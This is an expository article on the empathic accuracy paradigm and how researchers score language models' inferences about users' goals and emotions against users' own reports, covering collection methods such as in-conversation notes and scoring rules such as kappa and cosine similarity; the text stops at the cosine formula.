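# Scoring language models' guesses about users' goals against users' own reports

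## What the empathic accuracy paradigm is and how it reached language models

Empathic accuracy is how closely one person's guesses about what another person is thinking and feeling match that other person's own account. Psychologists measure it with a family of procedures called the empathic accuracy paradigm. The person guessing is the perceiver, and the person they guess about is the target. The target's account of their own thoughts, feelings or goals is the self-report. In this paradigm, the self-report is also the criterion, the answer researchers score each guess against.

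Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can take the perceiver's role. A chatbot often has to infer what its user wants from only a few typed lines. Researchers call this kind of inference user modelling, and one way to check how well a model does it is to ask the users. By 2024 researchers were scoring models this way, using a test that psychologists had built for people and product designers had then borrowed.

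### The procedure of Ickes and colleagues

In the first half of the twentieth century, psychologists ran scores of studies in search of the "good judge" of other people, but they measured accuracy differently from one study to the next, according to Zaki and Ochsner's *Reintegrating the Study of Accuracy Into Social Cognition Research* (2011). Some studies asked judges to recognise the emotion in a photographed face. Others asked them to rate someone's personality, and compared their ratings with expert opinion, the consensus of a group or that person's own ratings. In 1955 the psychologist Lee Cronbach pointed out that a judge could score well without any insight into the individual, and most researchers then abandoned the subject for more than 25 years.

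William Ickes and colleagues published the empathic accuracy procedure in 1990. Researchers film two people in conversation, typically sitting in a waiting room, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Empathy*. One of them, the target, then watches the film, stops it wherever they remember having had a particular thought or feeling, and writes it down. (Some researchers pause the film at fixed intervals instead.) Another person, the perceiver, watches the same film with the same stops and writes down a best guess at the target's thought or feeling at each one. Independent coders then compare each guess with the matching report and rate how close they are, usually on a three- or four-point scale. *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links* (Hodges, Kezer and colleagues, 2024) compares the perceiver's task to providing a director's commentary on the film running through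 the target's head.

For example, in *Sources of Accuracy in the Empathic Accuracy Paradigm*, Hall and Schmid Mast (2007) had pairs of students argue for eight minutes over the most influential movies of the past ten years, and offered two dollars to whoever got more of their own choices onto the final list. Afterwards the targets, the students whose thoughts and feelings others would later guess, watched a tape of their conversation. They were told to report only thoughts ("Why am I doing this?") and feelings ("beaten") that they distinctly remembered from the conversation, and to leave out any that first occurred to them while watching. The researchers put sixteen of these moments on a test tape, ending each excerpt right after the point where the target had placed the thought or feeling, and 197 other students guessed what it was.

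At one of these points the target had written "BORED!" A guess that the target was uninterested, bored and uncomfortable scored the full 2 points. "Calm, just listening; no emotion" scored 1, and a guess that the target was "kind of interested" scored 0. Perceivers averaged 6.87 out of 32 points across all sixteen items.

That average includes some students who saw only a silent film or read only a transcript, but it is not unusually low. *Empathic accuracy in design* (Chang-Arana, Piispanen and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier figures of about 20 percent between strangers and about 30 percent between people who have known each other for at least a year.

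The paradigm has two versions. In the dyadic interaction version, the perceiver takes part in the filmed conversation, and both partners can report their own thoughts and then guess each other's. In the standard stimulus version, which Hall and Schmid Mast used, perceivers watch a recording of people they have never met. Any number of perceivers can watch the same tape and judge the same items. In one well-known example, the tapes showed three psychotherapy clients, with thirty reported thoughts and feelings each.

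A conversation partner has advantages over an outsider. If the target senses a misunderstanding, they can say so and explain themselves better, which improves the perceiver's later guesses. Shared history also helps. Hodges and colleagues describe an early study in which people close to the target guessed better than strangers did because they knew what the target was referring to when the conversation turned to another place and time.

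### The version with a rating dial

A second procedure under the same name does without words altogether. Levenson and Ruef (1992), in *Empathy*, had 31 people watch fifteen-minute conversations between spouses and turn a dial to show, moment by moment, how they thought one of the spouses was feeling. That spouse had earlier rated their own feelings in the same way, and accuracy was the agreement between the two sets of ratings. (Levenson and Ruef mainly wanted to know whether accurate perceivers also showed bodily responses in step with the target's.)

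Jamil Zaki and others later adopted the method, which Hodges and colleagues call the Levenson–Ruef–Zaki paradigm. In *It Takes Two* (Zaki, Bolger and Ochsner, 2008), fourteen targets talked on camera about the four best and four worst events of their lives that they were comfortable describing. Each target then watched their own recordings and used a slider to rate how they had felt while speaking, from 1 (extremely negative) to 9 (extremely positive). Thirty-three perceivers each watched twenty of the clips and used the same slider to rate how they thought the target felt. The researchers averaged both sets of ratings over five-second stretches, removed the part of each value that carried over from the one before, and correlated the two series. This gave one accuracy score for each perceiver and clip, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

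The mean correlation was 0.47, but single scores ranged from −0.82 to 0.99. Part of that spread came from the targets, because those who described themselves as emotionally expressive were easier to read. Perceivers' ratings of their own empathy, taken alone, did not predict their accuracy. A perceiver's score in this paradigm therefore depends partly on who the targets are.

The two procedures measure different things. A correlation measures how well a perceiver follows the rises and falls in a target's ratings. If the target's ratings run 3, 4, 6, 7 and the perceiver's run 5, 6, 8, 9, the correlation is perfect although every rating is two points too high. (Some researchers use the size of the gap instead, which does count this error.) The perceiver also doesn't have to know what the feeling is about. Someone could track the mood of a man describing his divorce without knowing whether he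 is thinking of his wife or the lawyer's bill, and Zaki and colleagues say that their conclusions do not extend to the specific content of thoughts. Hodges and colleagues know of one study that measured the same people by both methods, and the two scores were uncorrelated. One study is limited evidence, but it is a reason to check which procedure any claim about "empathic accuracy" is based on. The Ickes version is the closer model for a user's goals, because a goal has content that a position on a slider cannot express.

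### Why the target supplies the answer

Personality psychologists can check a guess that someone is conscientious by asking the person, asking friends, or giving a further test. Friends and tests can't verify a guess about a passing thought, because only the target experienced the thought, and it may leave no trace in anything the target says or does. Hodges and colleagues therefore hold that the criterion has to come from the target "more or less by necessity".

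Tests that use actors' posed expressions avoid the difficulty, since the tester knows which emotion the actor was supposed to show, but the actor may not have felt anything. As far as anyone can tell, Ickes's targets really were bored or irritated during an unscripted conversation. Hall and Schmid Mast count this realism among the method's main strengths.

Hodges and colleagues now prefer the name "thought-feeling accuracy", because "empathic" suggests that people who read others accurately also wish them well. Accuracy can also help a negotiator or someone who wants to play on a partner's fears. Of the 79 papers they reviewed that used Ickes's method, 24 dealt with romantic couples and another six with caregivers or counsellors, and perceivers in both groups already had reason to care about the target. Fourteen of the papers related accuracy to some outcome for other people, and in thirteen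 of those, greater accuracy went with kinder or less aggressive behaviour, though often only under some condition. Hodges and colleagues think this may be partly because wanting to be kind leads people to make the effort to read others in situations where it helps. A chatbot that correctly guesses its user's worries could use the guess to reassure the user or to sell them something, and its accuracy score would be the same.

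### From designers to language models

Product designers often say that good design needs empathy with users, but they had few ways to measure whether a designer understood a user. Chang-Arana and colleagues used Ickes's method to measure this. One designer interviewed five professional woodwind players about life with their instruments. A second designer, who was also one of the researchers, only watched the recordings. The musicians reported what they had been thinking and feeling, and both designers tried to guess it. Their guesses captured about half of what the musicians had reported.

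Half is well above the usual 20 or 30 percent, but this may reflect the interviews' narrow focus rather than unusual skill in the designers. The earlier figures come from conversations that could go anywhere, while these interviews stuck to one subject, which limited what a person was likely to be thinking. A second study, *Reading the User's Mind* (Chang-Arana, Surma-aho and colleagues, 2020), supports this explanation, since designers inferred thoughts related to the design topic more accurately than other thoughts. The first study also found no significant link between a designer's accuracy and the quality of the resulting designs, but with two designers it could hardly have found one.

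*Reading Users' Minds from What They Say* (Zhu, Chong and colleagues, 2024) applied the paradigm to language models. It gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old models, the designers' task of guessing the goals behind users' comments on products. GPT-4's guesses came about as close to the users' own accounts as the designers' did. *Reading between the lines* (Oded, Rubin and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4, Claude and Gemini on transcripts of people telling emotional personal stories. The models did as well as 127 students or better, even though some of the students had watched the original videos.

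Hall and Schmid Mast's experiment helps explain how a system with only text can compete with people who see faces and hear voices. They gave some perceivers the full video and others only the sound, only the picture or only a written transcript. The words contributed most to accuracy, followed by tone of voice and then visual cues, which still contributed something. A test that uses only transcripts therefore keeps most of the useful evidence, in a form that a language model can read.

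Matching human accuracy is a modest standard, however, when the people miss half or more of what targets report. The tests also differ from ordinary use, where a chatbot takes part in the conversation, as in the dyadic version, and can ask what the user means. Zhu and colleagues and Oded and colleagues instead gave their models finished text from strangers, which put the models in the position of outsiders.

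### Fictional characters and real users

Most research on whether language models can reason about minds has used false-belief tasks rather than the empathic accuracy paradigm. These tasks are psychologists' classic test of children's theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) covers 58 papers on theory of mind in machines and finds that most of the work has relied on such tasks.

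In the version of the task used in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), one character puts an object in a box, and a second character moves it to a basket while the first is either in the room or away. The passage ends with an unfinished sentence such as "John believes the book is in the...". The right word is "box" if John was away and "basket" if he was present. In a related task, which Ullman reproduces in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), a character finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She cannot see inside, so she should believe that it holds chocolate.

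John has no thoughts beyond those the story implies, so the story's writer can set the correct answer without asking anyone what they believe. This makes the tests easy to score. Models have become good at them. In a much-cited study by Kosinski, GPT-4 solved 75 percent of the tasks, about as many as a six-year-old, according to *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025). *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) notes that the best models had reached human level by March 2026, but warns that the test stories probably appear in the models' training data.

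A high score on such stories shows that a model can follow who saw what, but it is weak evidence about how well the model understands users, because no narrator states what they think. Zhu and colleagues say they turned to the empathic accuracy test because design work depends on the circumstances of real people, and results from fictional stories may not carry over. Testing models on users is more relevant, but it lacks the guaranteed correct answers that stories provide.

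### The criterion problem

In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) asked people chatting with a language model to note privately why they sent each message. One user asked for help preparing for a trip. An observer who saw only the message would call this a generic travel question and assume the user wanted a checklist, which is roughly what the chatbot provided. In the private note, the user wrote that they were an inexperienced international traveller and anxious about the trip.

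The guess "wants a travel checklist" scores poorly against the note, and "is nervous about travelling abroad" scores well. Yet the observer's description is not false, because the user did ask for help with preparations. Suppose the same user had been just as nervous but had written only "I need to know what to pack" in the note, out of embarrassment or because the nerves did not seem worth mentioning. A model that took the message at face value would then score higher than one that correctly recognised the anxiety.

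The criterion problem is that the self-report may be wrong, incomplete or unstable, so a score measures agreement with what the target said, which may not be the truth about the target. A report can be incomplete because the user left something out, or unstable because the same user would have put the goal differently an hour later. It can also be wrong if people do not always know their own reasons. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that, under their own metric, a correct guess about something the user was not aware of counts as an error.

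## How the user's own report is collected

To collect a self-report, researchers must decide when to ask users about their goals and what kind of answer to accept. Someone using a chatbot to plan a week of dinners might say beforehand that they want to eat better. If a researcher stopped them after their third message, they might say they wanted to swap out the fish. If they reread the conversation the next day, they might say they had been trying to spend less. All three answers can be honest, but the same guess would score differently against each one.

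In Ickes's procedure, targets watch a film to help them remember single moments, then report on those moments in their own words. Researchers who study users of chatbots and search engines have often collected reports differently, and their choices affect the criterion against which guesses are scored.

### Private notes during a conversation

For ThoughtTrace (May 2026), Jin and colleagues recruited 1,058 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person chose two everyday tasks and had ten minutes to get a chatbot's help with each. Users did not know which of 20 language models was answering them. Some of the models were leading ones at the time, such as GPT-5.4, and others were small open ones.

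Users clicked a button under each of their own messages to open a private note that the chatbot could not see, where they wrote why they had sent the message. Another button under each reply let them note their reaction, including where and why they were satisfied or dissatisfied. After each task, users also described what they had done and what they expected from the chatbot. The resulting dataset contains 2,155 conversations, with 17,058 messages and 10,174 notes.

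Users were asked in the tutorial to write a note on every message, but at most 60 percent of the messages have one. The share may be lower because users could attach several notes to one message. About three quarters of the notes are 4 to 20 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so a user with a complicated motive probably wrote down only some of it.

"During the conversation" is also a loose description, because users could add notes at any time, even after the ten minutes had run out and the chat box had locked. Someone who explained their first message at that point could see the whole conversation, including replies they had not seen when they wrote the message. Every note has a timestamp, so researchers could separate notes written promptly from those written late, but the published scores combine them.

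Each note also concerns a single message, and the reason for a message is not always a goal. Jin and colleagues had GPT-5.4 sort the reasons into seven types. The largest type, at 37 percent, covers the user's underlying goal or motivation. Another 21 percent of the reasons are only to continue a task already under way, as in the note "trying to conclude". A model that correctly inferred the user's goal for the whole conversation would score badly against such a note.

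### How well models guessed the notes

Jin and colleagues had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 guess what the users had written. All three were leading models in spring 2026, but newer ones have since replaced them. To guess a reason, each model received the conversation up to and including the user's message. To guess a reaction, it received the conversation up to the chatbot's reply, plus the user's next message if there was one. It had to answer in one sentence, in the user's voice.

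A different model then compared the guess with the note and scored the guess from 1 to 5. A 1 meant that the two had no real overlap or contradicted each other, a 3 meant that the guess captured part of the note but missed its core, and a 5 meant that the two had the same meaning.

| Model | Reasons | Reactions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.83 | 2.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.02 | 2.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.94 | 2.40 |
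| Average | 2.93 | 2.54 |

These figures are not a sound basis for ranking the models, because the models did not all have the same judge. Gemini or Claude graded GPT-5.4's guesses, and GPT-5.4 graded the other two models' guesses. The averages are also hard to call good or bad, since no people attempted the same guesses for comparison.

Another figure from the same study gives a rough comparison. Jin and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate how much of each reason the user's own message already conveyed, again from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.22. This is higher than any model's score for guessing reasons. The two scales differ, because a message can cover the reason and contain other things as well. Still, a model might have done about as well by rewording the user's message. (The notes do contain something that the messages lack, since they helped models predict what users would write next.)

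Jin and colleagues describe four guesses that scored 1 out of 5 and failed in different ways. In one conversation, a beginner asked how to start a motorcycle, then what the switches do, and then "Is it a must for a riders licence". GPT-5.4 seems to have misunderstood the last question, because it guessed that the user wanted to know whether the licence test covers the switches. In the note, the user wrote about staying safe and not getting arrested.

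The second case is less clear. A student who was getting help with time management wrote that people at home kept interrupting to ask for favours. Claude Opus 4.6 guessed that the student wanted advice on handling the interruptions. In the note, the student wrote that they had felt close to a solution, remembered another big problem and decided to share it so that the chatbot could personalise its advice. Both can be true, because the model guessed what the student wanted, while the student explained why they brought it up just then. Much of the gap comes from these two ways of understanding the word "reason", so the guess was not the complete misreading that a score of 1 suggests.

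The other two guesses were about users' reactions, and in both the model drew the wrong conclusion from the user's next message. One user got a suggestion for a quick meal before the gym and replied that they had no microwave. GPT-5.4 guessed that they were partly dissatisfied, but in the note they praised the answer as detailed and well organised. Another user asked for a three-day workout plan and also received nutrition advice and tips. They then asked for a diet plan, which Gemini interpreted as approval, but in the note they complained that they had not asked for the extras.

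In *PersonaFactor*, Su, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a module that infers why a user would prefer a particular response. They report that it recovers most of the reasons in ThoughtTrace, which looks much better than the earlier result. But they used a different model, prompt and judge, so the improvement may not come from a better understanding of users. In normal use, the module can also list several reasons for one exchange, which would give it more chances to include the right one.

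### Whether taking notes changes the conversation

People who know they will have to explain their messages may write different ones. Jin and colleagues warn that users may adopt clearer intentions or stronger opinions than they would otherwise have, because these are easier to put into words. Someone undecided between a beach holiday and a city trip might settle on the beach. The tutorial may have added to this effect by telling users the researchers would evaluate the quality of their notes. Jin and colleagues think no method of collecting thoughts can avoid the effect entirely, and they treat the notes as reports that may differ from what people actually thought.

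It is unknown how much the note buttons affected what users typed, because everyone in the study had them. The conversations had a median of 8 turns, compared with 2 in two large collections of ordinary chatbot logs, but having ten minutes and a task could alone explain the difference. A researcher could measure the buttons' effect by hiding them from a random half of the users and comparing what the two halves typed.

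The effect could raise or lower a model's score. Users who settle on a clear goal will probably write clearer messages, which makes their goals easier to guess than in ordinary use. But a user who has just complained in a private note may feel less need to complain to the chatbot, which leaves the model less evidence to guess from.

The notes are also limited to thoughts users are aware of, and how much that leaves out is a separate question. Another limit is that the participants were paid recruits, mostly young and with at least some university education. Jin and colleagues argue that the participants resemble frequent AI users in age and education, and that ordinary users of a public chatbot would have no reason to write notes.

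### Reports given at once and reports given on review

Researchers can avoid disturbing the conversation by asking afterwards, but then targets may need help remembering it. Ickes's film provides that help, and it also shows them how they looked to other people, which they could not see at the time.

*What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) compares speakers' ratings of their own emotions with outside observers' ratings, using two existing collections of recordings. The ratings cover activation (how calm or excited the speaker was) and valence (how negative or positive the feeling was). The paper measures agreement by concordance, which is 1 when two sets of ratings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Unlike an ordinary correlation, concordance falls when one set is consistently higher than the other.

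In the IEMOCAP collection, speakers rated themselves after watching their own recordings, and their concordance with observers was 0.56 for activation and 0.78 for valence. In the MuSE collection, speakers rated themselves right after talking, and concordance was −0.04 for activation, effectively no agreement, and 0.30 for valence.

El-Tawil and colleagues think the difference in timing is the likely cause. Speakers who watch their recordings see and hear what the observers do, and they may judge the person on the screen instead of recalling how they felt. If so, their higher agreement with the observers would not mean that the later reports were more accurate. A model that is good at interpreting visible signs would also score higher against those reports, even if it were no better at identifying what the speaker had felt.

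But the two collections also differ in other ways. The speakers in IEMOCAP were acting, and actors try to make an emotion visible. An IEMOCAP rating also applies to a clip of about four seconds, while a MuSE speaker gave one rating for a monologue of about two minutes, which observers had rated in pieces of about twelve seconds. El-Tawil and colleagues first compared the observers' rating of each piece with the speaker's rating of the whole monologue. When they instead averaged the observers' ratings over the monologue, agreement on valence rose only to 0.35, and agreement on activation fell to −0.18. The mismatch in length is therefore probably not the main cause, but the acting could be. To find out, the same speakers would have to rate themselves twice, once straight after talking and once after watching the recording.

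Rereading a chat changes users' viewpoint less than watching a film of themselves would, because they have already seen every word. But they now know how the conversation turned out, so a user who asked a vague question and got a useful answer may remember having wanted exactly that answer.

People's reports are also more predictable when they talk about things that matter to them personally. El-Tawil and colleagues had a small open model, gpt-oss-20B, rate from 1 to 5 how much the content of each recording mattered personally to the speaker, then measured how well the same model predicted the speakers' own valence ratings. In MuSE, concordance was 0.8 for the most personal recordings, 0.49 at the next level down, and near zero at the two lowest levels. In IEMOCAP, it fell from 0.7 to about 0.25.

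El-Tawil and colleagues explain the pattern by suggesting that people may show more of what they feel when something matters to them. But since one model did both jobs, it may have given high ratings to the passages that were easiest for it to interpret. The spread of the ratings could also contribute, because if personal stories tend to be either very happy or very sad, even a rough guess will produce a high concordance. El-Tawil and colleagues found almost no correlation between personal significance and valence, but this does not rule out an effect of spread, since very happy and very sad stories would cancel out. Whatever the cause, the same model would probably score higher on a test about illnesses and break-ups than on one about errands.

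### Goals that change during a conversation

Researchers can ask users for their goal before the conversation starts rather than afterwards. Users then cannot adjust their answer to fit what happened, but they may well end up pursuing a different goal from the one they reported.

In *On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development* (2026), Wittig, Mailach and colleagues gave computer science students a GPT-4 chatbot for a four-month web development project that began in late 2023. Before each conversation, students had to pick an intention from a list, such as generating code, debugging or asking about a programming language, or type their own. To change it later, they had to start a new conversation. Two of the three groups of students had a chatbot that gave some extra guidance. Two of the researchers later read 135 conversations, 45 from each group, and decided which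 intention best fitted each message.

Every message matched the stated intention in only 38.5 percent of the conversations. In a third, more than half of the messages did not match. The first mismatch usually came at the second message, right after the chatbot's first answer. Students who had come to debug had at least one mismatch in 49 percent of their conversations, the lowest share of the three groups, compared with 75 percent for those who had come to generate code. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

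Drift doesn't explain all of these mismatches, because in about a quarter of the conversations the student's first message already didn't match the option they had chosen. Wittig and colleagues suspect that beginners find it hard to decide in advance what they want. Some students may also have clicked on an option just to get to the chat. The researchers judged each match from the text, without asking the student, so some of the mismatches may be their own misreadings.

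The later mismatches may not be changes of goal either. A student who asks for code, gets it and then asks what one line does has moved from "generating code" to a question about the language, but may have wanted a working login page all along. How much users' goals seem to change therefore depends on how broadly the researcher defines a goal, and a test should ask for the report at the same level of generality as the guess.

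ThoughtTrace shows a milder form of the same movement. GPT-5.4 classified 57 percent of the users' messages as building on the previous task and 12.5 percent as completely new requests. Because users explained their messages one by one, a guess about a message can be scored against the user's explanation of that message. With only one report per conversation, nobody can tell which messages it still applies to.

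Language models have trouble with changes like these. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, turned existing test tasks into conversations in which the user reveals the request gradually and sometimes changes it. Models from several families did substantially worse than when they received the full task at once. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, found that the average task score dropped from 0.476 to 0.384 as conversations contained more outdated and withdrawn requests. Telling the models what the user finally wanted helped, but they still did worse than with a single clear message.

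Both teams built the goal changes into the conversations, so they knew the correct goal at every point without asking a user. Researchers who work with real users have to ask. If they ask only at the start, a model that misses a later change will score higher than one that notices it, because the outdated guess still matches the report.

### Fixed categories and free text

A list of intentions like the one Wittig and colleagues used makes guesses easier to score. When users pick from a list, a guess either matches the chosen option or it doesn't, so no one has to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. This only works if users understand the options as the researchers do.

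Lewandowski, Drechsler and von Mach (2012), in *Deriving Query Intents from Web Search Engine Queries*, invited people who had just entered a search on a German search portal to answer three questions about it, and 549 did. The first question was whether they wanted a specific website they already knew. The second asked them to tick their reasons for searching on a list that included buying something, downloading a file and playing a game. The third asked them to describe the perfect result in their own words. The researchers used the ticked answers to assign each search to one or more standard types. Paid workers who knew nothing about the searchers had already sorted the same search terms, and the two sets of labels agreed exactly for only 11 percent of the searches.

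Outsiders often guess badly, which could explain the low agreement, but many of the searchers' own labels also looked wrong. For example, some people typed a web address such as Facebook.com but did not report that they wanted a specific website. After such checks, Lewandowski and colleagues considered only 260 of the 549 answers plausible. When they also counted people whose free-text answers were evidently about their searches in general, about three quarters of the answers failed at least one check.

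Forgetting is an unlikely explanation, since the questions came right after the search. Lewandowski and colleagues suggest that people may not have read the instructions carefully, may have found the questions confusing, or may not have known what they were looking for. The form also let people mark a search as local only if they had first ticked "product or service", so someone who wanted the town library's opening hours had no proper way to mark the search as local.

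However, some of the "wrong" labels may have been right. The researchers counted it as an error when someone searched for eBay without reporting a commercial interest, which on this form meant possibly wanting to acquire something. Someone checking whether their old sofa had sold could honestly have left that box empty. People who entered the same search terms also often gave different labels, but this doesn't prove an error either, because two people can type the same words for different reasons.

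Free text avoids the problem of missing options, but people can misunderstand an open question too. One searcher described the perfect result as "To select intelligently". Such an answer is easy to spot and remove, whereas a box ticked by mistake looks the same as one ticked correctly. Jin and colleagues collected free text and then had a model sort it into types, so the users' own words remained available for scoring. The drawback is that a person or a model has to judge how close each guess comes to those words.

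### Reports that nobody asked for

People also describe their feelings without any researcher asking. In *Fluent but Unfeeling*, Shu, Joshi and colleagues collected more than 33,000 Reddit passages in which the writer named their own emotion, typically after "I feel" or "I am". They hid the emotion word and had language models fill it in. For example, they hid the word "afraid" in a post by someone who had got a film role without any acting experience and worried that the director would find out.

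These people were not writing for a study, so a study could not have influenced what they wrote. But they were writing for an audience, and people who discuss their feelings on Reddit are not typical of chatbot users. The posts are also public, so the original wording may have been in some of the models' training data. The hidden words name emotions, so the test has little bearing on goals.

GPT-4o, now an old model, was the best of the chat models in the study. It found the exact word 31 percent of the time, or 36 percent when given four similar posts as examples. RoBERTa, a much smaller model built to fill in missing words, scored 32 percent without any examples, which suggests that the test partly measures skill at predicting words. Exact matching is also a harsh standard. Models often wrote "grateful" where the author had written "thankful", and received no credit.

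Shu and colleagues took 213 posts in which GPT-4o's word and the author's word expressed different basic emotions. They showed both words to three experts on emotion without revealing which was which. By majority vote, the experts preferred the model's word for 97 posts and the author's for 89. They found both equally fitting for 5 posts and reached no majority on the other 22. All three agreed on only 36 percent of the posts.

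The experts could judge only which word suited the text, not what the author had felt, so their votes do not show that the model was right. The votes do suggest that many posts fit more than one emotion. When a model misses the author's word for such a post, it may be because the text contains too little information, not because the model misunderstood it.

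## How a guess is scored against a report

In the Reddit test, a model that wrote "grateful" where the author had written "thankful" received no credit. Most researchers want to give near misses some credit, so they need a rule for turning a guess and a report into a number. The same guess can score well under one rule and badly under another, and researchers have not agreed on which to use. *A scoping review of empathic accuracy* covers 172 studies published up to September 2022 and finds wide variation in how researchers analyse accuracy.

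### Points from human raters

In the Ickes procedure, people judge how well each guess matches the report. *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples* (Hinnekens, Vanhee and colleagues, 2016) used it with 155 couples who had been together for about 12 years on average. Each couple spent 11 minutes discussing a problem in their relationship. The partners then watched the recording separately, with a pause every 90 seconds to report their own thoughts and feelings and guess their partner's.

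Four trained judges compared each guess with the partner's own report. They gave 0 points if the content was different, 1 if it was similar but not the same, and 2 if it was essentially the same. The score is a percentage:

accuracy = 100 × points earned / points possible

Eleven minutes allow seven pauses, and each guess about a thought can earn up to 2 points, so the maximum for thoughts is 14. Someone whose guesses earned 0, 1, 0, 0, 2, 0 and 0 would have 3 points, or 21 percent, which is close to the average. Men averaged 20.3 percent for their partner's thoughts and 21.3 percent for feelings, and women averaged 19.3 and 21.6 percent. The best individual score was 68 percent, and some people scored 0.

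A score of 21 percent can come from one exact guess and one near miss, as above, or from three near misses and no exact guess, so it isn't the share of thoughts the person guessed correctly. The percentage also depends on how many steps the scale has. *Searching for the Open Book* (Lewis, 2014) had judges score guesses from 0 to 3, so a partly correct guess earned a third or two thirds of the points instead of half. The perceivers, students who had just met and talked for five minutes, averaged about 22 out of 100. This doesn't show that strangers read each other as well as long-standing couples do, because the scales, judges and conversations were all different.

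Judges also disagree with one another. Hinnekens and colleagues report intraclass correlations of 0.67 to 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement. Averaging several judges' ratings reduces the effect of any harsh or lenient judge, but it is slow. With seven pauses, 310 people make more than 4,000 guesses about thoughts and feelings, so if four judges rate each guess, they make about 17,000 ratings in total.

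### Correlations and differences

Judges are unnecessary when the report and the guess are both numbers. Researchers who use the rating dial usually calculate a correlation over time:

r = Σ(xₜ − x̄)(yₜ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xₜ − x̄)² × Σ(yₜ − ȳ)²]

Here xₜ is the target's own rating at moment t, yₜ is the perceiver's guess at that moment, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages over the whole recording. Subtracting the averages keeps a constant error from affecting the correlation.

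The formula works badly when the target's feelings hardly change. Suppose a target reports 7, 7, 7, 8, 7 and a perceiver guesses 7, 8, 7, 7, 7. The two never differ by more than a point, yet the correlation is −0.25. If the perceiver had guessed 7 throughout, there would be no score, because the formula would divide zero by zero.

Other researchers measure the size of the gap. In a study of pairs of friends, Hung, Low and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback matters*, had one friend tell 30-second stories about happy and sad events. Continuous ratings might have disturbed the conversation and the brain recordings, so both friends gave a single rating at the end of each story, from 0 to 10, of how intensely the storyteller felt. One pair of numbers cannot yield a correlation, so the score for each story was:

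accuracy = 10 − |guess − report|

A guess of 8 scores 10 if the storyteller also reported 8, and 4 if the storyteller reported 2. By this formula, the perceiver who judged the steady target in the earlier example would average 9.6 out of 10 instead of getting a negative score.

A weakness of this scoring method is that safe guesses score well. If reports are spread evenly from 0 to 10, a perceiver who always guesses 5 will average 7.3 without listening to any stories. Hung and colleagues found that listeners were more accurate about happy stories than about sad ones. Listeners may be better at judging happiness, but storytellers' ratings of happy events may also have been more alike, which would make them easier to guess.

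### Two scores for the same conversations

Lewis collected both an Ickes score and a continuous-rating score from the same people. This is probably the one such comparison that Hodges and colleagues know of. The study had 212 students in groups of four. Each student talked to the other three in turn, then watched the recordings. For the first two minutes of each recording, they used a slider to rate how they had felt. The recording then paused five times for them to write down what they had been thinking. They then watched again and guessed their partner's feelings and thoughts in the same way.

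Students whose thoughts were easy to guess were not, on the whole, the ones whose moods were easy to follow. The correlation between the two scores was −0.06 (95 percent confidence interval −0.21 to 0.05). This suggests that the choice of score can change which users a language model appears to understand. The correlation compares how easy the students were to read, not how good they were at reading others, so it does not show whether the choice of score also changes which perceivers count as accurate. Lewis cites earlier studies in which people who were good at one kind of judgement were not reliably good at another, but those studies did not compare these two scores.

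The result is also weaker than the narrow interval suggests. Only three partners judged each student, so the estimates of each student's readability are noisy, which biases the correlation towards zero. Differences in readability between students were small and not statistically significant, which left little variation for the other score to correlate with. The two scores also came from different parts of the conversation. The slider covered the first two minutes, and nearly all the reported thoughts came later.

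### Agreement on categories

When users choose their goal from a list, the simplest score is the percentage of guesses that match. This rewards a perceiver for always naming the most common goal. Cohen's kappa corrects for it by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of matches, and pₑ is the share that would match if the perceiver assigned categories at random but used each as often as it actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

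Suppose 80 out of 100 users wanted information and 20 wanted something else. One perceiver guesses "information" every time and is right about 80 users. Chance agreement is also 80 percent, so kappa is 0. Another perceiver guesses "information" 80 times and is right 70 times, and guesses "something else" 20 times and is right 10 times. This perceiver is also right about 80 users, but chance agreement is 68 percent, so kappa is 0.38.

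Kappa depends on how common each category is, which makes it hard to compare across groups of users. If 95 of the 100 users wanted information, a perceiver who used the categories in the same proportions and matched 94 users would have a kappa of only 0.37, slightly lower than the second perceiver's. The basic formula also treats every mismatch alike, so mistaking a request to fix code for a request to explain code counts the same as mistaking it for small talk. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, but the researcher has to decide how similar each pair of categories is.

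### Cosine similarity and the study of designers

Zhu and colleagues wanted to score free text without human judges. For their March 2024 study, they asked people to write a comment about a product they had recently bought or meant to buy. They kept 24 of the comments, eight each about house cleaning, travel and digital entertainment.

The users then reported their goals at three levels, following a theory by the design researcher Hassenzahl. A do-goal is a task the user wants to get done, such as charging a phone. A motor-goal is a concrete step in using the product, such as plugging in a cable. A be-goal is the kind of person the user wants to be or the life they want to lead. Users also read a brochure on 13 psychological needs, including autonomy, comfort and security, and rated from 1 to 5 how strongly each need was connected to their goals.

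Twenty designers each read six of the comments and guessed the writers' goals and ratings, which gave five guesses per comment. Most of these designers were 25 or younger, and nearly half had little or no experience of research with users, so their guesses are a moderate standard for comparison. The June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also guessed the goals and ratings. Zhu and colleagues prompted each model in three ways: asking for the answers directly, having it first imagine the user's situation and then work step by step, and having it write five candidate answers at each step and vote for the best.

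To compare a guess with a report, the researchers used an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Theirs produced 3,072 numbers per text. They then calculated the cosine similarity of the two lists, a and b:

cosine = Σaᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

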